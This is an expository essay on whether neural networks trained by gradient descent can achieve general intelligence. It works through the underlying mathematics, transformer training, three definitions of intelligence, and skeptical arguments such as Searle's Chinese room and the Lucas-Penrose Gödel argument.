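# Whether Matrix Multiplication Trained by Gradient Descent Can Yield General Intelligence: The Skeptical Arguments and How They Stand

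## What the systems compute, how they are trained, and what counts as general intelligence

The leading AI systems of 2026 are artificial neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Running one consists mostly of multiplying tables of these weights (matrices) by lists of other numbers (vectors). An automatic procedure called gradient descent sets the weights, starting from random values and repeatedly changing them slightly to make the network's outputs less wrong. The best-known networks are language models, which first learn to predict the next piece of a text and are then trained further to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer.

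People disagree about whether matrix multiplication trained by gradient descent can produce general intelligence, the ability to learn and perform across the range of tasks that people can. Skeptics say that multiplication and addition can only fit statistical patterns, or that making such systems bigger is like piling up chairs to reach the Moon. OpenAI's Greg Brockman, however, thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) has already arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Fast Company Middle East quoted him on the timing of AGI's arrival: "we'll see that it's about this time and it's about this model."

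Part of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from imprecise terms. "Matrix multiplication" poorly describes what a network computes, and "general intelligence" has at least three meanings in the literature.

### One layer, and why multiplication alone is not enough

A network is a stack of layers. One layer takes a list of numbers x and returns another list y:

y = f(Wx + b)

W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of further weights called biases, and f is a function called the nonlinearity. To get one entry of y, the computer multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, adds a bias, and applies f. The standard textbook choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, f(z) = max(0, z). *"Obvious" Insights Take Time*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone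 Dies*, describes multiplication, addition and this replacement as more or less the three critical operations in a neural network.

Suppose someone deletes f. Two layers in a row then give

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

The product of two matrices is itself a matrix, so the right-hand side is a single layer. The same algebra reduces a thousand layers to one. If networks were "just matrix multiplication", the skeptics would be right, because depth would add nothing and even the largest model could only represent the kind of straight-line relationship that linear regression fits. The slogan leaves out the nonlinear functions between layers, which prevent this collapse.

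The smallest example of a function that a layer cannot compute without a nonlinearity is "exclusive or" (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Such a layer can only compute functions of the form p·x₁ + q·x₂ + r. For every function of that form, the outputs at (0,0) and (1,1) add up to p + q + 2r, and so do the outputs at (0,1) and (1,0). For XOR, the first pair must add up to 0 and the second to 2, so no weights compute it, however long the layer is trained.

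Two ReLU units are enough to fix this. Let h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and let the output be h₁ − 2h₂.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output h₁ − 2h₂ | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The unit h₂ stays at zero until both inputs are on, when it cancels h₁. Without the two max operations, the same weights give 2 − (x₁ + x₂), which is again a straight line and wrong at (0,0). The example comes from Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville's textbook *Deep Learning*. Cinar and Gaussier (2017) present it in the same order in their lecture slides, first showing that the two linear layers reduce to one product and then adding the ReLU.

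The method used for XOR can also produce something closer to programming. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* takes the rule "if x then y, otherwise z", where all three are 0 or 1. One unit computes max(0, x + y − 1), which is 1 only when x and y are both 1. Another computes max(0, z − x), which is 1 only when x is 0 and z is 1. An output unit that responds to either of them approximates the rule with an error of about 0.7%. A few multiplications with a simple nonlinearity between them can therefore carry out a conditional instruction.

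### One step of gradient descent

In those examples a person chose the weights. With billions of weights nobody can, and gradient descent does the choosing.

The smallest possible network has one weight w, no bias and no nonlinearity. Its prediction for an input x is wx. Suppose x = 2, the correct answer is 6, and w starts at 1. The prediction is then 2, which is off by 4. Training needs a measure of how wrong the output is, called the loss. Here the loss is the squared error, (wx − 6)² = 16.

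Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to w, which is 2(wx − 6)x = 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. A negative slope means that raising w lowers the loss. The update moves w against the slope, by an amount that a small constant, the learning rate, controls. With a learning rate of 0.05:

w = 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8

The prediction is now 3.6 and the loss is (3.6 − 6)² = 5.76, down from 16. Another step brings w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. Each step multiplies the gap between the prediction and the target by 0.6, so w approaches the correct value, 3. The procedure uses only the slope of the loss at the current w and is never given the value 3.

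Too high a learning rate can make the loss rise. At 0.3, the first step would move w to 5.8 and raise the loss to 31.36, and further steps would raise it more. Real training runs can diverge in much the same way.

Training a large network applies the same principle to every weight at once. The chain rule lets the computer work backwards from the loss through the layers to find a slope for each weight, a method called backpropagation. *"Obvious" Insights Take Time* dates neural networks to 1943 and the use of calculus on networks of several layers to 1967, but says the method became popular only after a 1986 paper. Even then, deep networks trained badly. One cause was the sigmoid, the older choice of nonlinearity, an S-shaped curve whose slope never exceeds a quarter. Backpropagation multiplies these slopes together, so ten layers shrink the signal to less than a millionth, leaving aside the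 effect of the weights, and the early layers barely change. Replacing the sigmoid with ReLU, which has a slope of 1 wherever its input is positive, helped, as did starting with smaller random weights. Both changes look trivial, which is a reason to be careful about claiming that a difficulty in training is one of principle.

The training procedure also bears on the argument about "mere" arithmetic, because engineers write and understand the code that adjusts the weights but do not write the weights themselves. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, from the same supplement, says that experts may know a great deal about the growing process and very little about the inner workings of what it grows. A person who knows that a network multiplies matrices, and that gradient descent set them, still doesn't know what function the finished network computes. That ignorance supports neither the claim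 that the network understands anything nor the claim that it cannot.

### A current system, from tokens to agents

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models built by a team at the Institute of Foundation Models of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. They are a good example because the team published the data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished models. The largest has 379 billion weights. Some other models are larger, such as the flagship of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, which has 1.6 trillion weights according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The K2-Horizon and DeepSeek models are both transformers, the design that nearly all language models share.

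Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The K2-Horizon flagship has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens and turns each token into a vector of 6,144 numbers. The vectors then pass through 61 layers, each with two parts.

The attention part of the network moves information between positions in the text. Three matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The network multiplies the current token's query by each earlier token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score for how well they match. The softmax function turns these scores into positive proportions that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2 and 0 become 0.88 and 0.12. The network then blends the values in those proportions. This is how a pronoun can take in information from the name it refers to, forty words back. Attention is another reason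 why "matrix multiplication" understates the computation. The matrix W in the formula Wx + b stays the same for every input, but attention computes its mixing proportions from each text, so the same weights connect different words in different sentences.

Attention also takes a lot of computation. The model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. The DeepSeek team describes this quadratic growth as a bottleneck for long reasoning, so the new model compresses the stored keys and values. At a million tokens, it needs 27% of the computation per token that its predecessor did.

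The other part of each layer is a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately and follows the pattern f(Wx + b) with a more complex nonlinearity than ReLU. In both systems this network is a "mixture of experts". Most layers of the K2-Horizon flagship have 192 alternative blocks, and a small routing computation selects 8 of them for each token, in addition to one that is always used, so only about 24 billion of the 379 billion weights are used for a given token.

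After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. These probabilities are the model's prediction of the next token.

**Pretraining** is the first and longest stage. The model predicts each next token in a text, and its loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of about 12.4. Giving the right token a probability of 1% brings the loss to 4.6, and 50% brings it to 0.7. Gradient descent lowers the average loss over 15.1 trillion tokens of text for the K2-Horizon flagship and 33 trillion for DeepSeek's. DeepSeek (2026) lists both public web data and licensed data in the model's technical documentation. The K2-Horizon team also used its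 own pipelines to generate about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, much of it worked reasoning in mathematics and code. A shorter phase then trains the model with the same objective on 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens and extends the length of text it can handle to 512,000 tokens.

**Reinforcement learning** changes the objective. The model makes its own attempts at a task, the attempts are scored, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. For K2-Horizon, the tasks include searching for information, using tools and scientific reasoning. The model acts in a contained computer environment, or with a search engine or a simulated user, and a program called a verifier scores the outcome. DeepSeek uses a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the model tries the same problem several times and each attempt's score is compared with the group's average.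 If success scores 1, failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Each success then gets a value of +0.75 and each failure −0.25, before some rescaling. Gradient descent uses these values to adjust the weights so that the tokens in the successful attempts become more probable.

The common description of language models as only imitating human text fits pretraining but not reinforcement learning, where a verifier can check a proof or run a program and accept a correct solution that no human ever wrote. People still ask how much reinforcement learning adds to what a model learns in pretraining. But the premise that a model "was only ever trained to predict the next word" is false of current systems, so an argument can't rest on it.

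Both teams train several specialists in this way and then combine them. The K2-Horizon team merges the specialists' weights directly, which takes a few minutes, and finishes by training the merged model on demonstrations. DeepSeek trains one model to match the specialists' outputs.

Reinforcement learning has had its largest effect on **chain of thought**. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that can produce a long internal chain of thought before they answer, and that learn through training to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. Each token the model writes is added to the input, and the whole network runs again. This relaxes the limit that a single pass places on how many layers can run in sequence. A 61-layer network that writes a thousand tokens of reasoning has run 61,000 layers one after another, with its earlier tokens available at every pass.

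The last addition is ordinary software around the model, which engineers call a harness. It lets the model's output trigger actions, such as searching the web, running a program or clicking a mouse, and feeds the results back in as new text. A model in such a loop is called an agent. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes an agent that fills in forms, tests software and works in scientific programs. When a long job exceeds the amount of text the model can process at once, the agent can also keep notes and search the earlier material. The harness can greatly affect performance. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

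In normal use, an agent's weights do not change. Whatever it picks up while working is stored in its context or its notes, and whether that can substitute for learning is a serious question. "The system" can mean one pass through the network, the network with its chain of thought, or the network with its tools and notes. A proof about a single pass may not apply to the network with its tools and notes.

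### Three meanings of general intelligence

The broadest definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They surveyed definitions by psychologists and boiled them down to one sentence: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which can be a game, a puzzle or anything else that takes actions and returns observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, which is at most 1. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program can describe. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so an environment whose description is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. This weighting is a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis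 that fits the data.

Under the formula, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores lower than a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, because Deep Blue does superbly in one environment and fails in the rest. This ranking seems right as far as it goes. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov could still play, but Deep Blue would need its engineers to modify it first.

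Nobody can calculate the score, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worked on a practical stand-in and conceded that building one is not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor in weighting them. Legg and Hutter themselves suggest that humans may not score especially well, since so much of the brain specializes in human senses. Under this definition, an agent's internal workings are irrelevant, so matrices that achieve the goals are intelligent, and "it's only arithmetic" is not an objection.

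François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) objects to measuring intelligence by skill alone, because a developer can produce skill at any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it did not know in advance. If two systems start with the same built-in knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. A fair test should therefore assume only what people seem to be born with, such as a sense of objects, of agents with goals, of small numbers and of basic geometry. The paper proposes such a test, the ARC puzzles.

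In Chollet's example of a network that learns a game, the "intelligent system" is the training algorithm, and the finished network is only a "skill program" that no longer changes. Applied to a language model, this means assessing gradient descent, which looks very inefficient next to a child after training on 33 trillion tokens. But a finished language model can also pick up a new task from a few examples in its context. One could just as well treat the finished model as the learner and its pretraining as prior knowledge, in which case it may look like a quick learner. Chollet's formalism permits either reading, and the verdict depends heavily on which one a critic picks.

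The third definition is the everyday one, matching people across cognitive work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) made it measurable. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper borrows a standard psychological model of human abilities and tests ten areas, including reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, each worth 10% of the total score. In its now dated results, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. A system with that zero and perfect marks everywhere else would score 90% and fall short of AGI.

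*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so AI should be judged by how quickly it adapts rather than by whether it matches humans. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems trivially meet them. It also warns that Chollet's definition may be too narrow, with a benchmark that measures aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

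The definitions can lead to different judgments of the same machine. Imagine a model that does most office work as well as a professional, needed more text to get there than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, and forgets each job unless it keeps notes. It is impressive by Legg and Hutter's informal standard, which doesn't consider how much training it needed. By Chollet's standard, the judgment would depend on how it handles new tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues would also consider its memory, and whether searchable notes count is debatable. Anyone who claims that a system will never be generally intelligent should therefore say which definition they mean.

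### Four claims that people run together

The question in dispute also hides more than one assertion. At least four are in circulation:

1. Some network of this kind, with the right weights, could be generally intelligent.
2. Gradient descent can find such a network.
3. Enlarging present methods, with more weights, data and computation, will be enough.
4. It will happen soon.

These claims differ a great deal in strength. The claim that a suitable network exists is about mathematics and perhaps philosophy, and it would hold even if no one ever found the weights. In the XOR example, a person can write down the right weights in a minute, which proves that they exist but not that training would find them. Gradient descent might be able to find a generally intelligent network, but only with some design or training signal that nobody has thought of yet, in which case enlarging present methods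 would not be enough. Whether present methods are enough also doesn't determine how soon general intelligence will arrive, since a new idea could turn up next year if they aren't, and the necessary computation could take decades to build if they are.

The skeptical arguments concern different claims. The objection that arithmetic can't amount to thought is about whether a generally intelligent network can exist at all, and if it is right, every claim that depends on such a network fails too. The worry that training gets stuck or settles for superficial patterns is about gradient descent. The analogy of the chairs and the Moon is about making models larger, as are the arguments from scaling laws, the fitted formulas for how loss falls as models grow. A person can find that analogy persuasive and still think that a neural network will one day be as intelligent as anyone. Enthusiasts also confuse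 the claims, usually by presenting a striking result from a trained model as evidence about when general intelligence will arrive, when it is evidence about gradient descent.

The meaning of "present methods" also changes over time. A skeptic who said that predicting text on a larger scale would never be enough was describing pretraining. The systems of 2026 add reinforcement learning against verifiers, long chains of thought, tools and notes, but they still run on matrices set by gradient descent. If one of them turned out to be generally intelligent, the skeptic might still have been right that scaling up pretraining was not enough, even though enthusiasts were right about gradient descent.

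## Whether simple arithmetic operations can add up to intelligence

Some skeptics reject even the weakest of these claims, that a generally intelligent network could exist at all. Their usual reason is that a neural network is "just math". The argument goes like this:

1. Multiplications, additions and functions such as ReLU do not think.
2. A neural network is nothing but a large number of these operations.
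3. Therefore a neural network cannot think.

The Vatican Observatory's *On artificial intelligence parrots and gears* argues against equating AI with human minds and compares an algorithm to the instructions on a tax worksheet. Nobody thinks a tax worksheet has a mind, and it's hard to see how making it longer would give it one.

### Parts and wholes

Both premises are roughly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A neuron takes in chemical signals, which raise or lower its voltage, and when the voltage passes a threshold the cell sends a pulse to other neurons. No neuron understands English, and neither do the sodium ions that flow through its membrane. If a brain is nothing but neurons and their chemistry, the same reasoning would prove that people can't think.

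*Aren't AIs "just math"?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls this kind of mistake a fallacy of composition, the assumption that a whole must share the limits of its parts. Its example is a picture of flowers, which a computer stores as ones and zeros although no digit looks like a petal. *Anna Karenina, a Book Like Any Other*, from The Algorithmic Bridge, quotes the biologist Michael Levin's answer to engineers who dismiss their own systems: "it's just linear algebra and you're just chemistry". Levin adds that people aren't just chemistry. The point is that algebra may be a poor level at which to describe a model, just as biochemistry is for a mind.

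A dualist believes that the mind is something more than the body, so that people don't think with their brains alone. Dualists can therefore consistently accept that neurons don't add up to thought and still hold that people think. But their argument then rests entirely on dualism, and the simplicity of arithmetic is irrelevant to it.

The XOR network is a counterexample too, since none of its units could compute XOR alone.

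Some properties do pass from parts to wholes, however. If every part of a machine is metal, the machine is metal. Similarly, stacked layers without a nonlinearity can still represent only straight-line relationships. A sound version of the "just math" argument would have to identify a property that general intelligence requires and show that arithmetic operations lack it however they are arranged. It would also have to explain why the same reasoning doesn't rule out intelligence built from neurons. The popular version says the missing property is thinking itself, then assumes that things that don't think can't add up to something that does, which is the point in dispute.

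The comparison with the brain rebuts an argument against thinking networks, but it doesn't show that any network thinks, since rocks also consist of simple parts. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 forum post, goes further and argues that every generally intelligent thing known so far consists of a huge number of simple, similar, connected units, and that decades of attempts to build one in another way have failed. The post concedes that this is not proof. One commenter objected that the transistors in any computer also fit the description, so the pattern may only show what general-purpose computing requires. The post and the commenter could both be right, and neither argument supports the view that simple parts are a handicap.

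### What the universal approximation theorem guarantees

Perhaps the missing property is range, if sums and products can only reach a narrow class of functions. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, ruled this out for continuous functions, those without sudden jumps. The theorem concerns a network with a single hidden layer of N units:

g(x) = v₁f(w₁·x + b₁) + v₂f(w₂·x + b₂) + … + v_N f(w_N·x + b_N)

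The input x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. Each w is a list of weights, each b and v is a single weight, and f is a continuous sigmoid. For any continuous function F of such lists and any margin of error ε above zero, some N and some choice of weights bring g(x) within ε of F(x) for every x.

In 1991 Kurt Hornik proved a more general version, which depends more on the layered arrangement than on the particular nonlinearity. Later work extended the result to every continuous nonlinearity that isn't a polynomial, including ReLU. Polynomials fail for much the same reason that straight lines do. For example, a hidden layer that squares its inputs can only ever produce quadratic functions.

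A small case shows how the approximation works. A layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and never by each other, so it has no direct way to compute x². But five ReLU units come close:

g(x) = 0.2·max(0, x) + 0.4·[max(0, x − 0.2) + max(0, x − 0.4) + max(0, x − 0.6) + max(0, x − 0.8)]

Each unit switches on at a different point and makes the line steeper. The result is five straight segments that meet the curve at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, and are never off by more than 0.01 between 0 and 1. Ten units would cut the maximum error to 0.0025.

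Cybenko's guarantee covers only a fixed range of inputs, and the same example shows how the network can fail outside that range. Beyond x = 1 no further unit switches on, so the line continues at the same slope. At x = 2 the network outputs 2.8, but the right answer is 4.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the network will be a practical size. Five units are enough for one input, but a network that covered 100 inputs by brute force, with ten points along each, would have to handle 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Many functions have enough structure to need a much smaller network, but the theorem doesn't identify them. It also doesn't show that gradient descent would find the right weights, only that they exist.

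Universality of this kind is also fairly easy to achieve. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that ordinary polynomials can approximate any continuous function on such a range, and nobody treated his result as a theory of the mind.

Still, the result supports the claim that a suitable network exists. One can describe a competent person's behavior as a function from everything the person has perceived so far to what the person does next. If such a function exists and is continuous or nearly so, some network approximates it over any limited stretch of experience, so the function is within reach of arithmetic. A skeptic can still object that the network might have to be as large as a table listing every possible conversation, which would make it useless.

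Nobody has shown that the network must be so large. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), writes that "we have no real idea of why neural nets have the power they do". His example of a hard problem is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Most theorists believe that no method solves such problems efficiently in general. Proving this would mean showing, among other things, that every possible set of weights fails, and Fortnow sees no good approach to such a proof. So theorists can't yet explain why networks of practical size do as well as they do, or set general limits on them.

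### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Theorists have a sharper result about the depth of transformers, and it comes closest to the sound argument that the skeptic needs. A 61-layer model performs 61 layers of computation whether its input is ten tokens long or a hundred thousand. A longer input adds parallel work but no sequential steps.

Some problems seem to need more steps as they get longer. Suppose five books, A to E, stand on a shelf and someone reads out a series of swaps. The task is to give the books' final order.

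| Swap | Positions | Order of the books |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | A C B D E |

The order of the swaps matters. Doing the second swap before the first would have given C A B D E instead of B C A D E, so counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough. Counting is enough for a light switch, because its final position depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, and a network can count a long list of flips all at once.

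*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) states the limit in terms of circuits. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by fixed-depth circuits of simple logic gates and majority-vote gates, where the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. Tracking the five books is among the hardest problems in a second class, NC¹, whose circuits may get slowly deeper as the input gets longer. If the two classes differ, no transformer can track sequences of swaps of every length in one pass, whatever its weights.

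Almost all complexity theorists believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it, even after a year in which AI systems settled many famous problems in the field. *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages* (Göller and Manuel, 2026) still treats the separation as unproven. In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a long-sought result about computing polynomials with only additions and multiplications. According to Fortnow's post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), that proof offers no technique for separating the traditional classes.

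Even if the conjecture holds, the limit may matter only for very long sequences of swaps. A network can combine neighboring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. If each round needed three layers, 61 layers would be enough for about a million swaps. The theorem rules out a single network that handles every length, which is a much weaker claim than that transformers can't combine long sequences of swaps.

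Trained networks fall short of that ideal. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, most with four layers, on a version of the problem with 60 possible rearrangements of five items, so a random guess is right one time in 60. The inputs contained between 8 and 128 rearrangements. When the networks did not write out steps, they did well on short inputs, but their accuracy fell sharply toward chance on longer ones. Deeper networks handled longer inputs before their accuracy fell.

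Writing out the steps removes the difficulty. The last column of the table is a chain of thought for the bookshelf problem. To write each new line, the model only has to read the previous line and apply one swap, which it can easily do in a single pass. In the experiment by He and colleagues, networks that wrote down the running result after every item solved every length they were tested on. When the researchers erased the chain before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. Chains shorter than the input didn't work either.

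The same team erased the written reasoning of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on two sets of competition mathematics problems, and accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens reduced it as much as deleting them all. These results are harder to interpret because nobody knows how well a single pass could do on such problems, and a model that has learned to rely on written reasoning may do worse without it than a model that never had any. The limit for the rearrangement task is known, given the conjecture, and the networks behaved as predicted.

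Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how the number of written steps affects what a transformer can solve. For an input of length n, letting the steps grow in proportion to the logarithm of n adds little. Letting them grow in proportion to n is enough for the swaps, and for anything else that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can track. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, the usual formal definition of "solvable by a computer in reasonable time".

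The proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine. To determine what a square of the tape contains, attention must find the last step at which the machine visited that square, which requires comparing positions exactly. But the transformer computes positions by averaging, so position 3 may appear as 3/10 at one step and 3/7 at another. The proof therefore pairs each fraction with 1 over the same denominator. The pairs (3/10, 1/10) and (3/7, 1/7) point in the same direction, so scaling them to the same length makes them identical, and attention can match them.

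The construction uses hand-picked weights, a somewhat idealized form of attention and as much room for text as the problem needs. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves doubt that running a large model for so many passes would be practical. A real model eventually runs out of context, just as a laptop runs out of memory. But a transformer's fixed depth can't be what keeps arithmetic from becoming intelligent, because a system that writes and reads its own notes doesn't have a fixed depth.

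The skeptic can still make a more radical claim, that some part of intelligence is beyond every computer program. A program can do anything that a network does with additions and multiplications, so if the claim were true, these operations could not add up to intelligence however a network arranged them. In *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport surveys the question and finds no generally accepted argument that any essential aspect of cognition is beyond every program, except possibly conscious experience. Three attempts at such an argument are well known.

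### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagines being locked in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, looks up the characters by their shapes and passes out the ones the rulebook prescribes. His answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word. Searle argues that a computer running the same rules has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

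Searle later restated the argument as three premises. The first is that programs are purely formal, meaning they manipulate symbols by their shape. The second is that minds have contents, in that their thoughts are about something. The third is that manipulating symbols by shape is not sufficient for having contents. He concluded that running a program is not sufficient for having a mind.

The usual reply is that the whole system, including the rulebook and records, might understand Chinese even if Searle doesn't. He plays only the processor, and nobody claims that the processor understands Chinese. Concluding that nothing in the room understands because the man doesn't is again arguing from a part to the whole. Searle answered that he could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply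 say this would only put a second system in his head, one whose understanding he couldn't access, and at this point both sides rely mostly on intuition.

Searle held that the brain is a biological machine with the causal powers to produce a mind, and that a program only simulates those powers, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. His position therefore distinguishes neurons from programs, which the popular "just math" argument fails to do, but he never identified what those causal powers are.

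The dispute hardly matters for the question of general intelligence, because Searle stipulates that the room's answers are perfect. If such a room could also handle new tasks, it would count as intelligent by Legg and Hutter's standard and by that of Hendrycks and colleagues. Searle's argument is about understanding, so it is compatible with a machine that outperforms every human at every intellectual task.

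In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about two thirds of the philosophers who answered the question said that Searle's Chinese room does not understand. Searle defended the argument until his death in 2025, and critics now apply it to language models that hold convincing conversations.

### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician's insight

The philosopher J. R. Lucas (in 1961) and the physicist Roger Penrose (in *The Emperor's New Mind*, 1989, and *Shadows of the Mind*, 1994) tried to show that people can do something no computer can. They relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a program can apply. For any formal system F strong enough for basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, then F would prove something false. So if F proves only true statements, G is true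 and F can't prove it.

Lucas's argument then takes three steps:

1. The mathematics that a given computer can prove corresponds to some formal system F.
2. A human mathematician can see that the statement G for this system is true.
3. The computer can't prove G, so the mathematician is not equivalent to that computer, or to any other.

The weak point is the second step. A mathematician can see only that *if* F is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, then G is true. A computer can prove that conditional statement too. To assert G outright, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and nobody would know that about a system complicated enough to match a human mind. Hilary Putnam made this objection before Lucas's paper appeared.

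Penrose took this objection seriously, and his conclusion in *Shadows of the Mind* is more careful. He argues that mathematicians do not use a *knowably sound* procedure, meaning one they could recognize as never leading to a false result. They could still use a procedure whose soundness nobody can check, though Penrose thought it implausible that evolution would have produced one. But a trained network is such a procedure, since no one can establish from its weights that it is sound. A model that guesses, makes mistakes and corrects them also isn't limited to the theorems of one consistent system.

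Unlike Searle's argument, this one is about performance, because it predicts a difference in the mathematics that people and machines can establish. No such difference has appeared so far. In November 2026, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Human mathematicians had failed to prove the original hypothesis since 1859. Days later, OpenAI's models settled how fast matrix multiplication can be. Aaronson (2026) explains in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n to the power 9/4, and that no method can do better.

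These proofs don't logically refute Lucas and Penrose. Lean is a formal system with its own Gödel statement, and a defender can say that machines should be good at searching for proofs inside such a system. But the argument now puts very little mathematics beyond the reach of machines. A defender has to identify mathematics that people can do only with the disputed kind of insight, and none of the famous open problems has turned out to be an example.

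Few logicians accept the Lucas-Penrose argument. Penrose still defends a version of it, along with the proposal that consciousness depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the most sweeping claim of the three. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that a machine equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* condenses the argument:

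1. To build artificial general intelligence, engineers must emulate in software the kind of system that produces human-level intelligence.
2. Human-level intelligence is the product of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system.
3. Nobody can model complex systems mathematically in a way that would let a computer emulate them.
4. So artificial general intelligence is impossible, at least on computers.

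According to Simon (2023), a review of the book, the argument depends on the premise about modeling. That premise is somewhat plausible. In a complex system like the weather, small measurement errors grow until a detailed forecast is worthless after a couple of weeks, and the brain is surely no easier to predict.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith's book shows at most that artificial general intelligence is practically impossible with today's mathematics, not that it is logically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith haven't ruled out other kinds of theory that might succeed.

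The first premise looks even weaker. Predicting a particular complex system is different from building another system that does the same job. No one can forecast next month's weather in Lisbon, but a simulation can produce a month of weather that would be normal for Lisbon. Likewise, a machine can translate as well as a human translator without predicting what any particular translator would write. People learn from each other to speak and do arithmetic, though they can't model one another's brains. Engineers can also train a network without a model of the brain, if they have a way to score its outputs and a procedure that improves the score. Whether this is enough for general intelligence is an open question, and the difficulty of modeling brains doesn't settle it.

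Landgrebe and Smith's claim is about performance, so what machines do can count as evidence against it. As Simon summarizes it, machines will master neither human language nor social life. Elon Musk had said in 2020 that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years. The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) presented Landgrebe and Smith's position as a reply to Musk, saying that this wouldn't happen by 2025, or ever.

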